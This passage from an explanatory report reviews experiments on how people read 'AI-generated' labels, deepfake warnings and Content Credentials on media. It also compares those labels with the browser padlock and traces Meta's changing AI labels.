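The experiments fall somewhere between these situations. Most used written summaries, and all tested people working alone, without the discussion that happens in a jury room. But Thompson and Newman's participants typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on the task and had to answer factual questions correctly before they could continue. If people struggle with a likelihood ratio under those conditions, they are unlikely to use one correctly after a glance at a phone.

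The weak evidence effect could plausibly carry over to labels, because a short phrase is enough to produce it. A viewer who reads "weak evidence of AI" under a picture may conclude that the picture is real, even though the evidence slightly favors AI. The risk would be smaller if the effect depends on people expecting a prosecutor to bring better evidence, since most people probably don't think of a platform as a prosecutor. Showing the whole scale was the remedy that worked best with phrases, but a platform could do this only in a panel that people have to open.

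Users may also judge provenance evidence by its type, as participants did when they gave DNA more weight than a shoeprint even though the expert reported the same strength for both. They might trust a "cryptographic signature" more than a detector's estimate even if tests had shown the two to be equally reliable in a particular case. They would probably not treat a ratio of 1,000 differently from a ratio of one million either, so showing the difference on a label would be of little use.

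People are much less likely to undervalue labels the way mock jurors undervalue forensic evidence. Mock jurors have a reason to be cautious because they are deciding whether to convict someone, and they can imagine a frame-up or a laboratory mistake. Someone who sees "AI-generated" under a stranger's photograph has little reason to hesitate and may never have considered that the label could be wrong. The forensic results are therefore no reason to assume that people will trust labels too little. The percentages for the prosecutor's fallacy shouldn't be applied to labels either, because they vary so much with the task.

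The fallacy would do most harm in feeds where AI pictures are rare. But even users who avoided it and understood the ratio would rarely have a starting estimate to multiply the ratio by. Unlike jurors, who can form one from the other evidence they have heard, social media users rarely know how common AI pictures are among comparable posts.

In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people were most sensitive to the strength of evidence when it was given as a match probability. The equivalent for a checker is its false alarm rate. "This tool wrongly flags 1 in 100 pictures not made by AI" is easier to read than a likelihood ratio, but it leaves out how often the tool catches AI pictures. In the worked example, a reader given only the false alarm rate could conclude that the likelihood ratio was 100. It was actually 39, because most AI pictures came from tools that did not add the mark.

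Unlike jurors, label readers might benefit from repetition. Most jurors hear a forensic expert once or twice in their lives, but people could see the same label every day and gradually learn what it means. They could learn how reliable it is, though, only if they later found out which labels had been wrong, and that seldom happens.

The forensic experiments do not test these predictions about labels. The papers Morrison and colleagues reviewed concern DNA, fingerprints, footwear marks and voice recordings, and none tests a likelihood ratio or verbal scale on a provenance label. Morrison and colleagues started from known forensic studies and followed their references, so they could easily have missed such a test by social media researchers.

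Anyone who tests how people understand provenance labels should ask about origin and truth separately. Morrison and colleagues recommend asking mock jurors about the source of a trace when the expert's ratio concerns the source, because jurors' answers about guilt also depend on everything else they believe about the case. Similarly, someone could correctly understand that there is "strong support" for the claim that a camera took the Padang photograph and still disbelieve its caption. If the experimenter asked only whether the post was believable, that person's answer would look like a failure to understand the label.

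## What do people conclude from an "AI-generated" label, and from its absence?

An "AI-generated" label describes where content came from, but people often want to know whether a post is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduced belief in posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The labels may have made people think harder about each claim, or people may have read "AI-generated" as "false". The experiments can't show whether people separate origin from truth, because every AI image in them was misleading and reading the label as "false" always gave the right answer.

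### An experiment that separates origin from truth

To find out which it is, an experimenter also needs true claims with AI images and false claims with ordinary photographs. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. There were six posts of each kind, with claims like these:

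| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made image | People tried to save ballots from arson in Washington state | Somebody saw an unknown species at Chernobyl |
| AI image | Lady Gaga will appear in the TV series *Wednesday* | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England |

Most of the posts came from fact-checking sites. Those sites had too few true posts with AI images, so the researchers rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true.

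The control group saw no labels. Another group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of all 12 AI images. For the mislabeling group, the label was missing from four of the AI images and wrongly appeared on four of the human-made ones. After each post, participants said whether they believed its claim and how confident they were.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues considered whether labels remind people to think about the truth of every post, remind them to do so only for labeled posts, or give them a shortcut, where they treat labeled posts as false and unlabeled posts as true. The results fit the shortcut explanation. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group. Its percentages are approximate and come from the odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model for a typical post and participant.

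| Image | Claim | Effect of labels | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | False | Fewer people believed it | up about 3 points |
| AI | True | Fewer people believed it | down about 5 points |
| Human-made | False | More people believed it | down about 3 points |
| Human-made | True | No clear change | up about 1 point |

The top row shows the intended benefit, with participants rejecting false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it was not. The other two statistically clear effects were harmful. Labels made people doubt true claims because of the picture beside them, and made them more willing to believe false claims that came with real photographs.

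In this experiment, half the claims with AI images were true, and so were half the claims with human-made images. The label therefore gave no information about whether a claim was true (a likelihood ratio of 1). Participants still used it to judge the claims, even in the mislabeling group, where a third of the posts were labeled incorrectly.

These results have several possible explanations. People may think the platform labels all false posts, so a post without a label must have passed a check. Labels may draw attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks such as miscaptioned photographs. People may also dislike AI images, or see no good reason for a genuine news story to use one. Dislike of AI could explain why belief in true claims fell, but not why people became more willing to believe false claims with real photographs. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

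About 76% of participants wanted the labels on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers at least a little. The labels had no measurable effect on participants' confidence.

### How large is the harm?

Accuracy alone can mislead, because somebody who calls every post false will get all the false ones right. Psychologists therefore use a measure called sensitivity, or d′, which describes how well a person tells true claims from false ones regardless of how suspicious they are in general:

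d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, and F is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who believes 40% of true claims and 40% of false claims has a d′ of zero, because their answers don't depend on whether a claim is true.

Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two label groups combined. A participant with average suspicion and a sensitivity of 0.47 would believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones. At 0.41, they would believe about 40% and 25%. The difference is roughly one extra mistake in every 100 posts.

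The evidence for this overall decline in how well people judge posts is also weak. The p-value was 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the comparison includes the people who saw wrong labels, although sensitivity did not differ measurably between the two label groups. The evidence that people take the shortcut of confusing origin with truth is much stronger, since each of the three clear effects in the table had a p-value of 0.002 or less.

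If the effects in the table held in a real feed, labels would reduce overall belief in false posts only when AI images accompanied more than about half of them. In a feed where most false posts used old photographs, like the Padang flood picture, labels would do more harm than good. The effects might change, though, if people who kept seeing labels on false posts came to rely on them more.

Real users also behave differently from study participants. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told all participants that the task was to identify false claims, and told the label groups what the labels meant. Someone scrolling for entertainment may miss the label, or may rely on it even more as a shortcut because they spend only a few seconds on each post.

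### Do other experiments find the same confusion?

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, but they also lowered people's belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. This result supports the finding about true claims with a sample eight times as large.

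But *It Works When It Works*, which also tested political images, found that labels had no effect on how true people thought an image was, or on whether they said they would engage with it. Labels did make people think humans had been less involved in making the image, whether or not AI had really made it. So some people, in some settings, seem to judge origin and truth separately. Or the experiments may have missed a small effect, since the effects Höltervennhoff and colleagues found were only a few percentage points.

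In a Chinese experiment, an AI label lowered the credibility of accurate science posts and raised the credibility of false ones. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate eight short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site. GPT-4 had written all of them, half accurate and half based on debunked rumors. A random selection carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

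This pattern may have appeared because the notice made readers less sure of their own judgment, which would move their ratings toward the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang had deliberately chosen accurate posts that people in a pretest found credible (scores above 3.5 out of 5) and false posts that they found dubious (1.5 to 2.5). The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that labels help misinformation. It also comes from text posts, and it conflicts with what Höltervennhoff and colleagues found for false claims with AI images.

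### What people infer from a missing label

Concern about unlabeled content is older than AI labels. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues described an "implied truth effect" in experiments on fact-checking. When some false headlines carried warnings, people found the headlines without warnings more believable. On a scale from 0 to 1, warnings lowered belief in the flagged headlines by about 0.032 in the first experiment and raised belief in the unflagged ones by about 0.011. A missing warning may mean that a fact-checker approved the headline or that nobody has checked it.

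In the implied authenticity effect, which applies the same idea to origin, people think unlabeled content is more authentic because other content has labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for this effect in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Each person saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

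Labeling an AI image lowered its rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Being in a group that saw labels raised the ratings of unlabeled images by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* likewise found that labeling only some AI images made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

This is not necessarily a mistake. AI had made or altered half the pictures shown to people who saw no labels, but only three of the nine unlabeled pictures shown to people who saw labels. Someone who knew how the experiment worked should have lowered their estimate of the chance that an unlabeled picture involved AI from 50% to 33% before looking at it. Participants' judgments shifted much less than that.

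The ratings of real photographs rose by 0.024, which is an improvement. The ratings of unlabeled AI images rose by only 0.011, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore does not show that labels made people more likely to be fooled by unlabeled AI images. But Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that it was too small to establish a difference between the two increases.

How much a missing label should count depends on coverage, the share of AI-made images that the platform labels, just as it does for a watermark check that finds nothing. If half the images in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 10% of those and no real photographs, an unlabeled image still has a 47% chance of being AI-made. If it labels 90%, the chance falls to 9%. Users almost never know the coverage, so even someone who reasons perfectly can't tell how far to trust an unlabeled image. Labeling other people's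 AI-made images also helps a propagandist who keeps labels off their own fakes, because it makes unlabeled images more believable.

*It Works When It Works* found little sign of an implied authenticity effect for unlabeled AI images. According to its analysis, seeing labels led people to infer that unlabeled images were real but also made them more suspicious in general, and the two effects canceled out. This explanation is plausible and could account for why results differ between studies, because a slightly different set of posts might make one effect outweigh the other. But it is harder to establish than the overall result, because separating two opposing effects usually requires extra assumptions.

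Concluding from a missing label that a claim is true is a more serious mistake than concluding that a human made the image. In the group that Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed correct labels, every unlabeled image was human-made, so participants would have been right to conclude that AI had not made it. Their mistake was to find the accompanying claim more believable. The German experiment can't separate these two inferences, because its participants judged only whether the event had happened. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that earlier research on text headlines found no such effect on unlabeled content, so it may be specific to images.

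### Why a label can lower perceived accuracy without reducing persuasion

If labels make people doubt content, they might also make it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested this in mid-2024 on a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Random sampling makes the results easier to generalize than those from online volunteers. Participants read a mock BBC article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For about half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

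The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but had no measurable effect on how likely they were to support it or on their concern about online misinformation in general.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion more directly by asking 1,601 Americans for their views before and after they read a message. GPT-4o wrote the messages, each arguing for a policy that most people had no firm opinion about, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author.

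The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people told that AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, yet the messages persuaded this group about as much as people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label might therefore have reduced the messages' effect by up to about a fifth, but probably not more.

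These experiments had slightly different results. In the British one, people thought the labeled article was less accurate but supported the policy just as much. In the American one, the label changed neither persuasion nor perceived accuracy. Every group in the British experiment read an article, so it doesn't show how persuasive the article itself was, and if the article persuaded nobody, a label could not have made it less persuasive.

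The British result may partly reflect an effect on opinions that was too small to detect. If an article's persuasive effect shrinks in proportion to its perceived accuracy, a 4% reduction in a ten-point effect is 0.4 points, which an experiment of this size would be unlikely to detect. A label can clearly change what people say about a text while changing their opinions too little to measure.

The two questions also differ because the author's identity is an obvious clue to an article's accuracy, while support for a policy depends on the reader's values and on whether the arguments seem good. A reader who learns that ChatGPT wrote an argument for basic income may suspect that a statistic is wrong but still find the argument convincing. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have especially little effect on logical, evidence-based messages like theirs, and might matter more for messages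 that rely on personal stories.

An argument is equally good whoever wrote it, so people who ignore the label on one are not necessarily making a mistake. A picture or recording that serves as evidence is different. If a post offers a video as proof that an official took a bribe, and AI made the video, then the video is not proof. So we can't use findings that labels don't weaken AI-written arguments to judge whether labels work on fake evidence.

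### Deepfakes that still influence people after a warning

In two of the three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake that replaced his face with another actor's. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

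In the second experiment, which had 275 participants, some people also read a warning before the video. It said either that deepfakes exist or that somebody had flagged this particular video as one. The table gives the share who judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
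| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in the control group. The specific warning therefore had a large effect, but nearly half of those who received it before the deepfake still relied on what they saw. Each group had only 34 to 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the other experiments had similar results.

Some people relied on the video even though they believed the warning, while others may not have believed it. In the first experiment, 52 people read the specific warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of them (54%) still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, the video appeared to show a social media star known for being vegan confessing to eating meat, and 15 of the 30 people who knew it was fake still relied on it.

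Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation. Carter does not exist, so participants had almost nothing except the fake video to judge him by, and some may have treated his confession as part of a fictional story. In real life, people might already know something about the politician, and could wait for a news report.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave participants more background in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake made people less likely to think the politician guilty, but they were still more likely to think so than people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment,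 some participants were also told that the witness had been convicted of fraud. Among people given both the warning and this information, the video still had about half its effect on judgments of guilt.

One explanation is that people want a complete story. The briefing named no other suspect, so people who rejected the accusation may have kept suspecting the politician because they had no alternative. If so, a warning would work better if it came with the true account, though neither experiment tested that. The warning's wording may also have contributed, since readers could reasonably take "likely to be false" to mean that the accusation might still be true.

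A label on a deepfake is therefore useful but doesn't undo the effect of watching it. In these experiments the warning came before the video, and participants in the British study had to look at the warning for at least five seconds. A small label in the corner of a post would probably do less, though none of these experiments included one.

### The cost to genuine recordings

False warnings can also make people rely less on real evidence. In the second experiment on John Carter, the share of people who relied on the real confession fell from 89.7% without a warning to 65.8% when the experimenters falsely called it a deepfake. In the third experiment, the same false warning reduced reliance on the real video only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and it didn't significantly increase suspicion that the video was fake. How much harm a wrong label does therefore seems to depend on the case.

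Users worry less about wrong labels on human-made images than about missed fakes. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked which error was worse, 34% of people chose unlabeled AI images, 17% chose wrong labels on human-made images, and 48% said both were equally bad. In focus groups the team held before the experiment, a few people were surprised to learn that real images could be wrongly labeled. One group then realized that such a label on a historic photograph might lead people to question the Holocaust.

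The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for a related problem. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is a deepfake, without fabricating anything or needing a label, and hope that enough people believe the claim.

Clark and Lewandowsky think their results support this concern, but they tested only part of it. Their false warning appeared to come from a social media platform, whereas the liar's dividend depends on a denial by the accused, who has an obvious reason to lie. The most relevant result may be that the general warning lowered the average rating of Carter's guilt after the real video from 2.18 to 1.49, on a scale from −3 to 3, although it did not make people more likely to say that the video was fake. A liar may therefore only need to remind people that deepfakes exist. Clark and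 Lewandowsky recommend against such general warnings.

People mistake real photographs for AI images even when no one has falsely called them fake. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. People who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real. The researchers conclude that these beliefs drive behavior, but they randomized only which image people saw. Readers who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

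WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people document abuses on video, worries that if audiences come to expect a signature as proof that a recording is genuine, they may dismiss genuine footage that lacks one. Many people can't sign what they film because their phones are too old, and others don't dare to because a record of where and when they were filming could put them in danger.

Labels on genuine pictures could make unlabeled pictures look less genuine. This is a prediction, the opposite of the implied authenticity effect, in which "AI-generated" labels can make unlabeled pictures look more genuine. Some indirect evidence for it comes from fact-checking. Pawelczyk and colleagues recount that when Pennycook and colleagues added a "Verified" mark to some of the headlines, the extra belief in unmarked headlines disappeared. Pawelczyk and colleagues present this as a possible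 remedy for implied authenticity, but such a mark could also remove deserved trust from real footage that is unmarked.

The problem would also get worse as signing became more common. Today a missing signature means almost nothing, because hardly any cameras can sign. Suppose that one day 90% of genuine news videos carry a valid signature and no fakes do. A fake would then be ten times as likely as a genuine video to be unsigned, and a viewer who knew nothing else about an unsigned video would be right to become much more suspicious of it. For the Nepalese villager's flood video, though, the missing signature would still not be evidence either way, because a video from that old phone would be unsigned whether it was genuine or fake. To judge it fairly, a viewer would have to know what kind of phone the villager had.

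## Do credentials on authentic media lead people to trust the right things?

News organizations have begun attaching Content Credentials to genuine photographs, hoping that readers will trust a picture more if they can see where it came from. A valid credential shows who signed the record and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since signing. Experiments have found that such labels can raise trust, but sometimes they raise trust in things the credential doesn't cover.

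### Experiments with news photographs

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with 6,114 adults in Norway, the UK and the US. Each participant saw six previews of news articles, each with a headline, a photograph and an opening paragraph. Three came from an outlet that people in that country tend to trust and three from one they trust less. In the UK, for example, these were BBC News and The Sun, respectively. Some participants saw no label under the photographs. Others saw the Content Credentials logo, a short panel with details such as the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described edits and the outlet's checks on the picture.

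Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how far they trusted information from the outlet, and whether its pictures were fair, accurate and unbiased, which the researchers call image credibility. They also rated transparency, meaning how clear it was who had made the picture, when, and so on. The table gives the gains over no label:

| Label | Trust in the outlet | Image credibility | Transparency |
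|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Short panel | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The transparency result does little more than confirm that people read the panel, since a panel that shows a date makes the date clearer. Average trust rose from 3.91 to about 4.4, although in the US the logo alone made no difference. Each step up in detail raised trust in the less trusted outlets by about 0.05 points more than in the others. At that rate, a full panel would close about 0.16 points of the roughly one-point gap, and the evidence for even this small difference is fairly weak (p = 0.037).

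The BBC's own research, reported in *Media Provenance* by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, found that showing provenance information had a "primarily neutral impact on trust", although trust increased among people who don't use the BBC. BBC researchers told a conference that their regular users already trusted the broadcaster, and that the information added little above a medium level of trust (Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*). Trattner and colleagues, however, found that labels raised image credibility slightly more among an outlet's existing readers. It is therefore unclear which readers respond most.

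Trattner and colleagues also cite a BBC study in which credentials increased trust among 83% of participants, which is hard to reconcile with "primarily neutral". The BBC may have used different methods. In a live trial on its website, it asked people who had used the panel whether the panel affected their trust. These people were presumably more interested in provenance than most readers.

The BBC also found that, without provenance information, people trusted photographs from members of the public most, then stock images, then the BBC's editorial images. That order is odd, since pictures from the public are the most likely to reach the newsroom from an unverified source. With provenance information, people trusted all three about equally, because trust in the editorial images went up.

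For the live trial, the BBC therefore concentrated on pictures and videos from the public. BBC Verify, its verification team, compares such material with known locations and weather, and searches for other copies online. The BBC put the results in a signed manifest and displayed them under the picture. These results are much more useful than a camera's signature for judging whether a caption is true, although readers still have to trust the BBC to have done the checks well.

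### Raising trust is different from calibrating it

Suppose a reader believes 60% of the true claims they see and 40% of the false ones, and a label raises both figures by ten percentage points. If half the claims are true, the label increases trust, but the share of correct judgments stays at 60%. If 90% of the claims are true, as they might be on a good news site, that share rises from 60% to 68%. If only 10% are true, it falls from 60% to 52%.

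Trattner and colleagues measured only how much trust rose. To show that credentials also helped people trust the right things, they would have needed pictures or outlets that deserved less trust, and their materials were poorly suited to this. They deliberately left out AI-generated images. Most of the articles were about finance and the economy, with stock or editorial pictures that were unlikely to mislead readers badly. In Norway, they left out the least trusted outlet because of its history of spreading misinformation. This was responsible, but that outlet could best have shown whether credentials also raise trust where people shouldn't give it.

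Some of the provenance details were not real either, because the researchers wrote the missing ones themselves. They could verify little about how anyone had edited the pictures, so they put the same placeholder text in every edit section. Participants had no way of knowing this. The experiment shows that a detailed panel is persuasive, and a panel full of invented details might well be just as persuasive.

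Participants also said they were more willing to trust "information from" the outlet in general, not just the photograph, although a correct date on a picture of a bank is little reason to believe The Sun's inflation figures. Trattner and colleagues think the labels increased trust by making the images more credible, because the labels had no remaining effect on trust once the analysis adjusted for image credibility. But they randomized only the labels, and participants rated the images and the outlet at the same stage of the survey, so trusting the outlet more may have led people to rate its images as more credible.

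There is a reasonable case on the other side. Trattner and colleagues argue that provenance details make an image easier to inspect, which reduces ambiguity and makes the outlet more accountable. An outlet that names the photographer, date and place gives critics details they can check. They also cite a review of earlier studies, which found that people are worse at recognizing true news than false news. If readers of reputable outlets are too suspicious to begin with, raising their trust is an improvement, as in the example where 90% of the claims were true.

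I think this argument works as long as honest outlets provide such details more often than dishonest ones do. If 60% of honest outlets and 20% of dishonest ones published full panels, readers would be right to trust an outlet with a full panel somewhat more. If dishonest outlets then started publishing panels as often as honest ones, a panel would no longer be evidence of honesty, but nothing in the experiment suggests that readers would trust it less.

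A better test would measure people's decisions. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, proposes following a file from its creation to a dispute about it, and giving each reviewer only the evidence they would normally have. Researchers could then see whether the credential stayed with the file and whether it helped people reach the right conclusion.

### Credentials on misleading posts

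An earlier experiment did include false posts. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK a Twitter-like feed of nine pictures and videos. Five of the posts were honest, two were composites that combined several pictures to deceive people, and two were unedited but had false captions. One of the falsely captioned posts was a real photograph of a meteor above a volcano, taken from an angle that made the meteor appear to be falling in. The caption claimed that it had, but scientists calculated that it probably hit about 10 kilometers away.

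Participants rated how far they agreed with each post's claim on a five-point scale. They then saw the same feed with an icon on each picture that opened a panel of C2PA-style information, and rated the claims again. Feng and colleagues measured what they call correction:

correction = |first rating − accurate rating| − |second rating − accurate rating|

If the accurate rating is 1 and somebody moves from 4 to 2, their distance from the accurate rating falls from 3 to 1, so the correction is 2. A negative correction means the credential moved the person away from the truth. This measure comes much closer to measuring calibration than a question about trust alone.

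The credentials helped most with composites. Belief in the false claims fell by 0.92 points for the composite meant as entertainment and 0.82 for those on national themes, probably because the panel showed the original pictures. But each person saw two composites, both deceptive, so the experiment can't show whether people would also disbelieve an honest picture with an added logo.

The results for false captions look worse. Across the unedited entertainment posts, belief in the claims rose by 0.21 points, but the average correction was zero. This would happen if the credential made people more willing to believe false captions as well as true ones. The effect is small, but it is the mistake one would expect with the Padang photograph.

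About half the participants saw a feed in which some credentials were "incomplete", meaning that the record missed an edit, or "invalid", which in this study meant that somebody had tampered with it. The table shows how belief in the posts' claims changed:

| Credential | Honest posts | Deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed where all were normal | no clear change | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a feed with some faulty ones | +0.20 | −0.25 |
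| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

The rows contain different posts, so it is safer to compare judgments of the same post with and without the fault. People believed an honest news picture 0.43 points less when its credential was incomplete than when it was normal, and believed another 1.16 points less when its credential was invalid. These comparisons also avoid a weakness in the rest of the study. No group rated the feed twice without seeing credentials, so some of the other changes may have come from taking a second look.

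In Feng and colleagues' study, normal credentials on honest posts made no clear difference to belief unless faulty ones appeared in the same feed. This is closer to the BBC's neutral result than to the gains Trattner and colleagues found. One possible reason is that people in Feng and colleagues' study had to click to see the details, whereas Trattner and colleagues displayed them prominently under the picture, which they acknowledge probably exaggerated the effect.

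Some suspicion of a picture with an invalid credential is sensible if the reader knows that somebody has tampered with the record. But real credentials also fail because of expired certificates or a mass revocation like Nikon's. A drop in belief of more than a point on a five-point scale is too large for a fault that often has nothing to do with tampering. Feng and colleagues also warn that propagandists could exploit this reaction by deliberately damaging the record of an authentic picture to make people doubt it.

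Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the content. One participant liked "the color change that indicated there could be a problem with the image", but the color indicated a problem with the record. Participants still rated their understanding of the labels at 4.11 out of 5.

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) suggests that some people can value a disclosure about AI use without trusting the picture it accompanies. In the study, 15 viewers looked at posts about the conflict between the US and Iran, with pictures that AI had made or edited. The posts carried different amounts of information from their creators about how and why they had used AI. Viewers who thought well of a disclosure did not consistently trust what the picture showed. The disclosures were creators' own statements, not signed credentials, and 15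 people are too few to show how common this reaction is. But the reaction was right, because someone can be open about having made a picture of an event that never happened.

### What happened to the browser padlock

Web browsers have had the same problem for decades. The padlock beside a web address meant that the site used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that outsiders can't read or change the data in transit. It didn't show who ran the site. A phishing site, which imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords, can also use HTTPS, which protects the passwords from outsiders but not from the people running the site.

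von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser. Only 11% thought that the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. Google later used this figure to justify removing the icon. It needs some care, though, because 70% of respondents did pick the correct meaning. Most of those simply added others, such as that it was safe to enter data on the site. The remaining 30% expected some other protection and missed the correct meaning altogether. Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, reports an even lower figure of 5% for British adults.

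The survey also asked people to judge an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when there was no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The purchase was imaginary, so real behavior may differ. In a 2007 experiment that von Zezschwitz and colleagues describe, every participant entered a banking password even after the researchers had removed the padlock.

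More detailed information didn't stop people from treating a secure connection as a reason to trust the shop. Of the people who noticed that the padlock was missing, only about a fifth would have continued with their order. After they saw Chrome's information panel, which stated that the connection was secure, 78% would have. The researchers treat this reassurance as a benefit because the shop was legitimate, but a fraudulent shop with an encrypted connection would get the same panel. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that fuller Content Credentials produce more trust.

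The misunderstanding helped criminals. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ma and others in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. In their presentation of the survey, they also quote a security company's estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks used encryption certificates in early 2021. At that rate, even if every honest site had a padlock, a padlock would have been only about 1.2 times (1 / 0.827) as likely on an honest site as on a phishing site. Seeing one would raise a 50% chance that a site is honest to about 55%.

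On 2 May 2023, Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock icon (Chromium Blog, *An Update on the Lock Icon*). By then, according to Google, "nearly all phishing sites" used HTTPS and so displayed the lock (HKCERT, *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*). That September, Chrome switched to a "tune" icon, which apps commonly use for settings. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that Google hoped the new icon would lead people to security information without suggesting that the site was safe.

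Content Credentials and the padlock rely on similar digital signatures. Both give a narrow technical assurance that people easily mistake for a guarantee of honesty or truth, and deceptive people can obtain both. If credentials become common, a valid one will become weaker evidence of good faith, as the padlock did. Golaszewski and colleagues add that some of C2PA's promoters have overstated what it delivers, which encourages people to trust it too much.

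A C2PA credential that names its signer is more like a website certificate that names the organization behind the site. Such certificates were once supposed to protect people from phishing (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016, *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*). That precedent isn't encouraging either. A 2019 study of website identity indicators, which von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite, argued that passive indicators don't effectively help people make security decisions and that active warnings are more promising.

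The comparison with the padlock fails in other ways, some of which favor credentials. The padlock gives no information about a page's claims, while a credential may contain a date, a place or an original picture that contradicts the post. But a website's certificate at least belongs to the site the reader is deciding whether to trust. People can repost a photograph anywhere, and whoever writes the caption may have no connection to the person or camera that signed the file. A valid signature can therefore make a false caption more believable.

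Platforms can't simply copy Google's move from marking secure pages with a padlock to warning about insecure ones. Chrome could make that change because nearly all pages now use HTTPS, so an insecure connection is unusual enough to warrant a warning. Most genuine photographs still have no credential, so a warning on every unsigned picture would mostly flag genuine ones.

Encryption protects even people who have never noticed the browser padlock or who misunderstand it, whereas a credential on a miscaptioned photograph helps only people who read the credential.

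## What do platforms and laws now put in front of people?

Most people will never open a C2PA validator. They see a word or two that the platform has chosen to put beside a post. Platforms have changed these labels several times since 2024, and lawmakers have begun to set their own requirements.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began labeling a wider range of pictures, video and audio in May 2024, after its Oversight Board recommended a change. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company added a "Made with AI" label when it found an industry-standard AI marker in an image, or when the person posting said that AI had made the content.

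Photographers soon found the "Made with AI" label on pictures they had taken with cameras. PhoneArena described complaints from around the world about labels on photographs with only minor modifications. *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'* (2024) traced the problem to the metadata that programs like Photoshop write and the way platforms interpret it. Cropping a picture with Adobe's tool, or flattening it (merging its layers into one), may have been enough to trigger the label. The metadata may well have been accurate. If a program records that one of its AI features was used on a file, and a platform labels the file "Made with AI", the platform has misinterpreted the record.

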